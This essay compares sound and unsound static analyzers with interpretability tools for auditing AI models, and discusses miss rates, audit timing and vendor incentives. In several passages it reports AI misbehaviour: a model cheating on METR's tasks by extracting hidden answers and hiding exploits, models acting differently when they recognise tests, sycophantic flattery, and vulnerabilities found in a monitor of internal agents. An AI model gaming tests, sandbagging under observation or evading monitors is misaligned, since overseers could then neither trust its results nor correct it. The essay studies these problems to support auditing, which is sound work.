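Some static analyzers are sound. The best known is Astrée, which researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began to develop in 2001. According to their *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée proved that no run-time error, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array, could occur in the main flight control software of the Airbus A340. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC.

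Mathematical results from the 1930s imply that no analyzer can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it has run-time errors. Astrée can raise false alarms, but it doesn't miss real errors. It computes a set of situations that includes everything the program could do, and usually some things it couldn't, and raises an alarm if any of them is an error. If it raises no alarms, the program has no run-time errors.

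A shortened version of one of the university's examples shows where false alarms come from. X can be zero or any positive whole number:

```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B)
    Y = 1 / X;
```

An analyzer that tracks each variable separately finds that B may be true or false and that X may be zero, so it warns about a division by zero. The warning is false, because the program divides only when B is false, and then X can't be zero. Astrée tracks the relation between B and X, so it gives no warning.

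Eliminating such alarms took a lot of work. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003) started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. They traced alarms to their causes and refined the analyzer until the alarms disappeared. They estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines would have required several person-years of checking by hand. Souyris and Delmas, two Airbus engineers, report in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the company wanted no false alarms.

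This was possible partly because the property was narrow. The rules of C determine which operations are errors, so Blanchet and colleagues could extract the conditions from the source code without a written specification. The proof doesn't show that the software steers the aircraft correctly. The programs were also unusually alike. Airbus's tools generated them from control diagrams, and the programs used pointers sparingly and never requested memory while running. Astrée accepts many other C programs, but *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) notes that the tool can't analyze most of them precisely and efficiently.

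### Formal guarantees for neural networks

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a neural network follows a precise sequence of instructions, so formal verification is possible in principle. Sound verifiers for networks already exist, but they mostly prove local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph.

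Many of these verifiers work much as Astrée does. They start with the range of possible inputs, compute a range for each layer, and check whether any other answer could score highest. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how these ranges become too wide. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes their sum and their difference, then adds the two results. The second input cancels out, so the answer is twice the first input and lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that treats the sum and the difference as unrelated gets −4 to 4. Over many layers, the range can become too wide to prove anything. Better methods track these relations but need much more memory. Exact verification of even simple networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is always fast.

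Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. To discourage unsound results, their competition deducts as many points for one wrong answer as it awards for fifteen right ones. But a typical task is to verify an image classifier on inputs close to one picture, which is much narrower than verifying a chatbot.

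The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle to verifying a language model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try a number of inputs proportional to the size of the whole set. Practical verification therefore needs a set of inputs that compact rules can describe.

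*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor would want, because it uses a solver to check explanations of a model's internal circuits. At the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it verifies one behaviour, closing quotation marks. The proof holds for a specially constructed version of the model and a declared set of prompts, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set. Even a verifier that could handle a frontier model could not prove anything about flattery or deception, because nobody has defined either as precisely as the correct way to close a quotation mark.

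### How interpretability tools miss problems

All the interpretability tools on sale are unsound. Suppose the auditor from the earlier example gives the model another weak business plan, the model praises it, and the flattery feature stays at zero. The praise may be sincere, or the tool may have missed the flattery.

The SAE may have discarded the relevant information when it reconstructed the activations. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with probes for harmful requests. They trained the probes on some requests and tested them on others, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. Probes on the original activations were nearly perfect. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse on the unfamiliar requests, which suggests the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

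The SAE's dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept, or split the concept among several. Smith and colleagues found that no single feature could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even in the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. An auditor who checked one promising feature and found it inactive would learn very little.

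Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are most likely to miss rare concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. A tendency that a model shows once in a million conversations could easily be among the features an SAE misses.

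Artificial activations may differ from real ones in ways that matter. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The partly random versions scored nearly as well on standard tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. A vendor's good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that its dictionary contains what an auditor is looking for.

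An auditor may get a clean result by looking in the wrong place or for the wrong thing. Goodfire's published SAE reads only one of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Coverity's law, "No Check = No Bug", applies to the properties an auditor tests for as well as to code, so a deception probe won't reveal that a model favours one country's interests.

A model that flatters only certain users, or misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, may have nothing suspicious in its activations while it answers the auditor. Training can also make a model's internal signals harder to read. Steering can partly help when a model behaves differently under test, because it can weaken the model's belief that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's interpretability lead, Neel Nanda, reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering worked better than more complex methods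 in Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet.

Finally, the tool may be broken. A fault in the research version of Coverity's analyzer made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Such faults are easy to overlook because the tool still runs but finds less. When Coverity's researchers checked a large new program and found no errors, they first suspected that they had set up the tool wrongly, which is a good habit for auditors too. Some of Coverity's potential customers planted errors in their own code to see whether the tool would find them. An auditor could likewise test an interpretability tool on a model with a known flaw before relying on a clean result for another model.

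### The dispute over reliability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). People now find jailbreaks only by chance, one at a time. He argued that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. A clean result from a tool that made this possible would be much closer to one from Astrée.

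In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda writes that he once believed interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks its tools miss too much, and that nobody can measure how much without a known right answer. Ruling out deception is hardest, because an auditor would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, which could be 90% or 99.99%. Nanda is more hopeful about using the tools to show that a model is misaligned, but he thinks we learn little from finding nothing.

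A commenter replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Incomplete understanding could then protect against hidden behaviour, but current methods are far from making this possible. Another commenter answered that no explanation so far accounts for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that the exact strengths of the features in an SAE's reconstruction can carry unexplained behaviour, so a model rebuilt from labelled features might still do things nobody understood.

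One commenter argued that auditors need only find out whether deception is high and rising or low and falling as each generation of models helps to build the next. That is more realistic than finding every deceptive mechanism, but it still requires a tool whose miss rate stays roughly constant from one model to the next. Otherwise, a fall in its readings could just mean that the tool had stopped working.

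In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, chief executive Eric Ho says he is optimistic because AI researchers can read every weight and activation and repeat any experiment, while biologists have to work with imperfect measurements. He also guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so the field had hardly begun. A commenter on Nanda's post who had worked in neuroscience thought better access would not remove the fundamental problems that hold back both fields. Ho himself writes that success is not guaranteed. His argument is a good reason to fund the research, but it concerns what future tools might do, and outside auditors rarely have the access he describes.

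AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues, more pessimistically, that compressing a model into a few understandable features loses the edge cases, which are essential for safety. Korznikov and colleagues' results on rare features are consistent with this. The objection weakens clean results much more than findings, since a summary that omits rare cases can still be right about what it includes.

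The negative results led Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind to move away from fundamental research on SAEs, partly because other groups had found similar weaknesses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to match the apparent successes of SAEs in probing. But Smith and colleagues did not call SAEs useless. Their own SAEs had quickly shown that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in 2025, summarises Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to probes and recommended a portfolio of methods.

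In the example of 1,000 checks, a portfolio could lower the risk that a case that passes has a problem. Suppose the auditor adds a second tool that also catches half of the real problems and flags 10% of the sound cases. If the two tools miss problems independently, 25 of the 754 cases that pass both have a problem, and the risk falls from 5.8% to 3.3%. If the second tool misses the same problems as the first, it adds almost nothing, so here too a black-box test is a better second check than another tool that reads the same activations.

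The two sides disagree mainly about the future. Neither Ho nor Nanda claims that finding no problems with today's tools proves a model has none. The natural language autoencoders and neuron-level methods from 2026 give auditors better ways to find problems, but they still have no known miss rate for flaws that arise naturally.

### Counting the misses that come to light

Nobody can count a tool's unknown misses, but Facebook counts the ones it learns about in other ways. Its engineers record a "missed bug" when someone finds an error that one of their analyzers should have reported. They learn of missed security errors from outsiders who report vulnerabilities for a reward, from manual reviews and from investigations of serious incidents. For mobile apps, they also have crash logs.

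Facebook's security analyzer, Zoncolan, checks more than 100 million lines of code. After more than two years of use, the engineers knew of about 11 bugs it had missed, some because of faults in the tool itself. This count includes only the kinds of vulnerability that Zoncolan looks for. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, and many of the others were presumably of kinds it doesn't cover. An auditor who quoted only the 11 missed bugs would make the code sound much safer than it was.

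Facebook also accepts more false reports from its analyzers when a missed error could threaten security or privacy, and sends many of those reports to security specialists. This is close to what auditors need, and it shows that a company can tune an analyzer to miss fewer errors if the people reading its reports are willing to sort out the false ones.

Auditors of AI models could keep a similar record. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly. According to Goodfire's essay, OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off, but the problem became clear only when users complained after the release. If an auditor had used a flattery feature to clear that model, the complaints would have exposed the miss, and the auditor could have rerun the tool to find out why. Over many audits, the auditor could estimate the tools' miss rate as the share of problems discovered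 later that the tools had failed to detect. If users and researchers found 20 problems and the tools had detected 12 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 40%.

Such an estimate would probably be too low, because it would include only the problems people notice. Users notice when a chatbot calls every business plan brilliant, but they are much less likely to notice when a model recognises tests and hides what it can do, which is the kind of problem auditors most want interpretability tools to help them find. To investigate a missed problem, the auditor would also need access to the exact version of the model that had it, which the developer may already have withdrawn.

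## How findings fit into the work of an audit

When a tool finds a problem, somebody still has to act on it. Google and Facebook both ran static analyzers that found many real bugs, but their programmers didn't fix them. Both companies later got much better results by changing when and where the reports appeared.

### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

FindBugs searches compiled Java programs for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. Sadowski and colleagues describe how a small team at Google tried three times to get programmers to use it. In 2006 the team began running it every night and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few programmers visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual work and mixed new warnings with old ones.

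The team then sorted each night's new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, Google also held a company-wide week for dealing with the warnings, in which hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. When Microsoft (2009) announced a talk about the event, it put the number of issues removed at more than 1,500, perhaps because it counted them differently. By either count, most of the reviewed warnings stayed in the code, even though more than 80% of the engineers' ratings were "should fix" or "must fix". Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough for anyone to spend time on.

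On its third attempt, the team posted the warnings as comments in code review, where colleagues check a change before it joins the main code. This failed too. Programmers lost trust in the tool because of its false warnings, and each programmer could filter the comments differently, so people on the same project saw different results. Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its code-review tool.

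Google had more success with checks built into the compiler. The team first fixed every existing instance of a problem in the company's code, then made any new instance an error that stopped the build, because programmers had ignored compiler warnings. In a survey, programmers considered 74% of the issues flagged by the compiler real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already checked in. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the difference to testing and review, which have usually caught the serious errors by the time code is checked in.

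When a check is too uncertain to stop a build, the Tricorder platform now shows the check's results as comments in code review. Reviewers usually withhold approval until the programmer has dealt with them. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day.

Programmers at Google clicked on about 0.8% of the program analysis results they saw in 2014, according to Ljungberg, Åkerman and colleagues (2021) in *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis*, though a programmer can fix a problem without clicking anything. Ljungberg and colleagues also question whether Google's approach would work elsewhere, because Google keeps its code in one place and has standard tools for working on it. An outside auditor who visits several AI developers has neither advantage.

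### One analysis, two results at Facebook

Facebook's first attempt with its analyzer Infer resembled Google's dashboard. Infer ran every night on the company's Android code, and its engineers reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 reports to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none, although the engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When the engineers started running Infer during code review, programmers fixed more than 70% of what it reported.

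Speed made this possible. In *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues write that a full analysis could take over four hours, but Infer had to comment on a change within about ten minutes. They stored the results of the nightly run and used them to analyse only the functions a programmer had changed and those that depended on them.

Facebook's programmers gave two main explanations for the difference. First, a report from the nightly run interrupted their current work and made them recall code they had stopped thinking about, whereas during review they were already discussing the code. Second, nightly reports often reached someone for whom the problem was irrelevant, and the person who had caused it might even have left the company. A comment on a new change almost always reaches the person who wrote it.

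Some of the rise in the fix rate probably came from reporting different bugs. In code review, Infer reported only new problems, while the nightly list included old ones that had already survived testing and use. Google's survey suggests that programmers would have cared less about the old ones anyway. The first trial was also small.

Timing should matter in an audit for similar reasons. If an auditor reports that a model flatters users while the developer's staff are still choosing data for the last stage of training, the staff can change that data. After release, they are working on the next model.

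Getting the report to the right person will be harder than it was at Facebook, where a missing unlock could be traced to a line of code and its author. A flattery feature has no line number or author, and several teams may have contributed to the training that produced it. An auditor who can show that the flattery appeared between two checkpoints has a much better chance of finding someone to fix it.

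### Specialists who search for problems

Facebook's security engineers successfully use the kind of alarm list that its programmers ignored. Their analyzer, Zoncolan, follows untrusted data through the code to places where it could do harm. The engineers search its alarms on a dashboard, where they can filter by project, the data's source or destination, or the length of the path between them. They file a task for the product team for each real alarm, explaining how to make the code safe, and report false alarms to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the tool.

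Facebook's staff act on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and the tool finds 43.3% of severe security bugs, as mentioned earlier. The 80% includes reports shown in code review, so it doesn't measure the dashboard alone. In one six-month period, Zoncolan's offline analysis led to the discovery of 122 severe problems, while its analysis of new changes prevented 211. Reports on new changes were therefore more productive, but the offline analysis was still useful, whereas Infer's nightly list got almost no response.

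Unlike ordinary programmers, the security engineers search for vulnerabilities as their job, so a report doesn't interrupt other work. They can also block a change when on call, and they helped design the tool. Its developers started from a list of past severe incidents and asked how static analysis could have caught each one.

An outside auditor has a mandate to search for problems but usually can't block a release. Today's commercial interpretability tools were not built around a list of past AI failures. A vendor that wanted auditors as customers could start with one such failure, such as the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

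### An outside audit, step by step

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much time and staff an outside assessment takes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. That is roughly 28 weeks of work for one person. METR interviewed about 15 employees and published its conclusions a week after finishing. It was studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, so it mainly needed data on benchmarks, computing power and staff, and had little use for activations.

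An audit of a model's behaviour would go through similar stages. Suppose a developer claims that its new model doesn't recognise safety tests as tests.

During scoping, the auditor and the developer agree on the model version, the tests and what would count as failure. The auditor would choose a probe for test awareness at this stage and set its threshold before seeing any results. The auditor should also write down the assumptions its conclusion will depend on. Near the start of its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that mattered most to METR's assessment.

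The scope of an audit can shrink after it has been agreed. Bot Mutiny reports that in the 2026 assessment, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. If a developer similarly withdrew access to activations during an audit, the auditor would need to say so in the report.

The access stage often leaves auditors little time. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had API access for 10 business days. It tested the model on five tasks and did not assess its alignment. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one other version, along with the model's raw written reasoning. Neither arrangement would have let METR run a probe. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even in the much longer engagement at Anthropic,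 METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Interpretability tools would be most useful during exploration. The auditor could run the probe on thousands of test transcripts and read the highest-scoring ones first. The developer's staff don't need to see this list, because only the auditor must act on it.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such a list might help. The model cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. A probe for reward hacking could have pointed METR to more transcripts to check. METR would then have had to decide whether to exclude each confirmed case or count it as a failure, and that choice would have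 changed the measurement even if the developer did nothing.

To confirm a lead, the auditor could remove the clues that make a scenario look like a test and see whether the model behaves differently. The developer can help by searching its training data for another explanation. This work may take longer than the formal reply stage allows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received a draft of the public report one week before its planned publication. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves, and could leave the pilot silently before approving any of that information for release.

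A week may be enough to correct a date or a misdescribed safeguard, but not to investigate an unexplained pattern of activations. The auditor should therefore tell the developer about such a pattern as soon as there is good evidence for it, so that its staff have time to act on it. The auditor should record the finding before sharing it, because the developer might otherwise fix the problem quietly and the final report would not mention that the model ever had it.

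Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. This can take many exchanges. When METR reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it asked more than two dozen questions about specific passages, and Anthropic answered them.

The resulting review is an example of a qualified opinion, in which an auditor accepts a conclusion with stated exceptions. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR based its agreement partly on other evidence, including its own evaluations. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original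 review along with an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

An interpretability finding could support the same kind of opinion. For example, an auditor might accept that a model passed its safety tests but state that the probe found signs of test awareness in 6% of the transcripts, so its test results may not predict behaviour outside testing.

### What counts as acting on a finding

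Google's static analysis teams measure success by the number of bugs fixed, because a long list of reported bugs had done little good. An auditor can't rely on that measure alone, since only the developer can change the model.

| Action | Who decides | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | The developer's training or product staff | Repeat the original test on the new version |
| Delayed release | The developer's management, or a regulator with the power to order it | Obtain the written decision and the conditions for release |
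| Qualified opinion | The auditor | Publish the exception and the evidence for it |

Auditors need to check reported fixes. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. An audit contract should therefore include time after the report is published for the auditor to test again.

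Delaying a model's release is the closest equivalent to an error that stops a software build. Google allows no false alarms in checks that can stop a build, and a developer would probably be just as reluctant to delay a release because of a probe score. A behaviour that the developer's own staff can reproduce is much harder to dismiss. If a finding consists only of a reading of the model's internals, a qualified opinion may be the strongest action available to the auditor.

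Readers may still be unable to judge that opinion. In the October 2026 assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, but readers had to trust its judgement about what the evidence showed. A developer might also ask an auditor to redact the layers, features and example texts behind an interpretability finding, because they reveal how the developer's model works.

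### Who can operate the tools

An auditor needs people with several skills. An engineer has to load the model, record the right activations and make sure the tool hasn't changed the model's behaviour. The audit also needs someone who knows which behaviours would be dangerous, who may not be the engineer, and someone to design comparisons that could prove an attractive finding wrong. Few auditing organisations will have all these skills for every risk, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia.

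Google had a similar shortage with FindBugs. Only a few people knew how to write new checks, so the small team had to do all the work. Google later made contributing easier, partly with a tool that creates a check from examples of code before and after a fix. By January 2018, people outside the Tricorder team had written 125 of its 146 analyzers.

Subject experts could also help build probes, because probes are trained on examples. A biosecurity specialist who has never trained a probe could write pairs of dangerous and harmless requests, and an engineer could use them to train one. The engineer would still need to check for accidental differences between the two sets.

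The agent in Goodfire's Silico is supposed to take over much of the engineering. It probably makes a small team more productive, but an auditor has to know whether it can also choose the right experiments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from METR's tests of public models. One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much better on tasks whose results a computer could check.

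By that standard, an agent should be good at recording activations and calculating a probe's false-alarm rate. Deciding which control texts would expose a misleading feature label is closer to designing an evaluation. METR didn't test models on interpretability work, and models are improving quickly, so this limit may not last. But AuditBench's agents often failed to use what their tools had found. For now, an audit team using Silico needs at least one person who could have designed the experiments without it.

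That person should also check that the agent ran the experiments it describes. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating included hiding exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. An agent built on such a model might look for a shortcut when an auditor asks it to find strong evidence of deception. The auditor can guard against this by keeping the raw activations, rerunning a sample of the experiments with separate code, and sometimes giving the agent a model with no known problem.

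### When the model changes every week

An audit's findings may be out of date by the time they are published, which makes them less useful. METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 contains observations from 23 September 2026 but was published 47 days later, on 9 November. By then METR had published its longer assessment of Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it directed readers to that assessment instead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November but covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

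If a developer updated its model every week, a report that took 47 days to appear would describe a version at least six updates old. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to be issued with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under their plan, auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major changes when they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. METR's Frontier Risk Report fits the periodic part of this plan. It assesses companies over a fixed month, independently of their product releases, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

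Infer's combination of a slow nightly analysis and quick checks on each code change is an imperfect model for the automatic part of an audit. Infer can identify which functions depend on a changed one and skip the rest, but further training can alter weights throughout a model, and nobody can tell in advance which behaviours will stay the same. The auditor therefore has to rerun all the quick checks after every update and accept that they cover much less than the original audit.

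A probe takes little enough compute to rerun after each model update, but an update can also stop it from working. Suppose a probe for test awareness flags 30 of 500 test transcripts in the audited version and only 5 after an update. The model may now recognise fewer tests, or it may represent that recognition differently, so the probe misses it. The auditor can check with 100 reference transcripts in which a model openly says it is being tested. If the probe flagged 90 of these before the update and flags 88 afterwards, it probably still works. If it now flags only 20, the auditor has to retrain it before drawing any conclusion from the drop. This check isn't perfect, because the probe could still detect awareness that a model states openly but miss awareness that it doesn't state.

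Someone also has to receive the alarms. Facebook sends urgent Zoncolan reports to an on-call security engineer, and an audit organisation could have a similar rota of people with the power to suspend a published conclusion. The organisation would need access to the activations of every new version, long after a team like METR's had left. Without that access, it can keep testing the public model's answers but can't rerun the probe, so any part of the conclusion that depends on the probe should lapse when the model is first updated.

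## The incentives of vendors, buyers and auditors

An auditor who reruns a probe after every update needs someone to pay for the tool, the staff and the access. Whoever pays can influence how the tool develops. Static analyzers changed a great deal to suit their buyers, who did not always want what an auditor would want.

### What sold static analyzers

Coverity sold its analyzer through free trials on the customer's own code. *A couple billion lines of code later*, a set of slides by Chou, Chelf and colleagues about the company's early years, describes trials with one day for setup and two hours for presenting the results. Coverity's visiting engineer had never seen the code, which could run to millions of lines, and had no time to weed out bad reports before the meeting. The engineer also hadn't built the tool, but had to explain any report the people in the room asked about.

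The trials rewarded a tool for finding errors that looked serious and were easy to explain. According to Bessey and colleagues, the easiest sale was to a group that had suffered badly from a particular bug the week before, if the tool found that bug. If it didn't, the hundreds of other errors it found made no difference. Chou and colleagues mention that Coverity lost a huge sale because its tool, which found lots of bugs, missed one division by zero.

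Customers could also mistake an improvement for a fault. Chou and colleagues give the example of a trial with 700 reports, after which Coverity removes 300 false ones. If the customer reruns the tool before buying, it will presumably seem to find less than before.

Customers could use a Coverity trial to look at bugs, but had to pay extra to fix them. Black Duck, which now owns Coverity's product, still has such a rule in Japan. Under its *“AS IS” Temporary Evaluation License Agreement*, a customer who uses trial results to correct its code agrees to buy a year's licence at list price.

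Interpretability vendors have similar reasons to prefer a striking demonstration to a measured error rate. They can easily show in a meeting that a flattery feature activates on a notorious chatbot reply. Measuring how often the feature misses flattery takes months and will probably make the product look worse.

### Why managers disliked better tools

Once a company had bought the analyzer, its managers wanted the number of reported errors to fall, because a falling line on a graph could earn them a bonus. Bessey and colleagues describe a company where version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors. The programmers fixed about half of them. Then the company upgraded to version 3.6, and the count rose to 3,600. The manager was furious, both because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and because the old version had missed so much. (Chou and colleagues give the new count as 2,600,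 but even that is more than double the 1,200 that remained.)

Some customers therefore never upgraded, and a few kept paying for renewals without installing the new versions. Others avoided upgrading before a meeting or a release. The companies that most often put off upgrades before a release were those that used the tool to decide whether the software was ready, so they relied on an old version when a better one would have helped most. Most large customers upgraded once a year and restarted the count.

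Coverity called changes in findings caused by a new version of its tool "churn", and tried to keep churn below 5% per release. One new version explored the two branches of each decision in the opposite order, and the number of errors it reported changed by 20%. To give customers steadier results, the company gave up random search and used time limits only as a last resort. Both techniques would have helped with very large programs, so the tool found fewer real bugs as a result.

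An AI developer's managers would have the same reasons to dislike a better probe. Suppose an auditor's probe for test awareness flags 60 of 1,000 transcripts. The developer retrains the model, and the count falls to 30. The next year, an improved probe flags 75. The auditor can run both probes on both models to see how much of the rise comes from the new probe, but the headline number still looks bad. The developer would prefer the old probe, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to agree.

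### Licences that forbid comparisons

Buyers could choose better if they could read independent comparisons, but many licences for static analyzers forbid publishing them. Engineers call this restriction a DeWitt clause, after the database researcher David DeWitt. In *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, Miller and Heymann trace the practice to 1983, when Oracle changed its licence after a conference paper compared the speed of seven database systems, including Oracle's.

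Miller and Heymann quote three licences for commercial analyzers in use in 2021. Under one, customers may not "perform, publish, or release to any third parties any benchmarks or other comparisons". Coverity's *Product License Agreement* from 2010 likewise barred customers from showing outsiders how its results compared with those of other products. Black Duck's *Terms of Service* (2024), the standard terms for its online services, go further and forbid customers to "publish any findings regarding or resulting from use" of the service, or to use it to provide services to others. Read literally, Black Duck's terms would stop an outside auditor from using the service at all without a separately negotiated contract.

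The clauses have had some effect. In 2009 Miller and a colleague compared Coverity and a rival tool, Fortify, with a skilled analyst working by hand. The tools found only a small percentage of the serious vulnerabilities the analyst found, and they reported thousands of flaws with no consequences for security. Both licences allowed publication at the time, but Miller and Heymann write that both now prohibit it. Years later, one company's lawyers demanded that the university withdraw the paper, but the university refused and prevailed.

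Other researchers hide the product's name. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), tested six tools on programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. They give the names and versions of the five free tools but withhold both for the commercial one, "to protect the company". The tools detected between 20% and 53% of the vulnerabilities, whereas earlier tests on artificial bugs had often reported detection rates of around 80%. The study shows buyers that those earlier tests overstated detection rates, but not how well any named commercial product performed.

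Vendors have a reasonable argument against relying on benchmarks. GrammaTech's *Using benchmarks to assess static analysis tools* discusses a Toyota study in which GrammaTech's own analyzer, CodeSonar, did best overall but scored zero on one category of bugs. GrammaTech investigated the zero and concluded that such test suites can mislead buyers. It also admits to liking these studies "mostly because CodeSonar always does very well". The criticism of the test may be correct, but readers could judge it only because Toyota's results were public.

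### A vendor's error rate and an independent one

Vendors can still publish their own figures. Kapur, a marketing executive at Sonar, which makes the code analyzer SonarQube, reports in *How SonarQube minimizes false positives in code analysis below 5%* that users judged 3.2% of the issues they reviewed in 2025 to be false positives. They reviewed more than 137 million issues, so about 4.4 million were false positives by their judgement.

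The figure covers only the issues that users gave feedback on. Kapur doesn't give the total number that SonarQube reported, and users may have ignored the rest because they looked wrong. As an invented example, suppose the tool reported 500 million issues and half of those without feedback were false. About 37% of all reported issues would then be false, but the published figure would still be 3.2%. Users can also be wrong about the issues they do review, as Coverity's customers often were.

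An independent test found much higher rates of false reports. In *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2022), Lenarduzzi, Pecorelli and colleagues ran SonarQube, Coverity's free service and four other analyzers on 47 Java projects and checked by hand whether the reports were right. Between 14% and 82% of the reports were wrong, depending on the tool. SonarQube's share was therefore at least 14%, more than four times what Sonar now claims. The tools also hardly ever agreed on which lines had a problem.

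The two figures can both be right, because the versions, code and judges differed, and SonarQube may have improved since 2022. But a buyer who saw only Sonar's figure would expect about one false report in 30, while the independent test suggests at least one in seven. An interpretability vendor could produce an equally attractive number by counting how often subscribers click to reject a feature's label. An auditor would also need to know how many labels nobody had checked.

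### Who owns Goodfire and who buys from it

Chou and colleagues describe a British company that hired an Indian one to write software and then disputed the quality of the code. The two companies agreed to settle the dispute using Coverity's tool, and both were happy with the result. This was close to a third-party audit, and it probably helped that neither company had a stake in Coverity.

Goodfire could not fill that role as easily, because Anthropic has invested in it. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025) lists Anthropic among the investors and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the reasons for the investment. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Some of Goodfire's seed money came from a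 fund that Menlo Ventures runs with Anthropic. Menlo Ventures led the 2025 round and took a seat on Goodfire's board.

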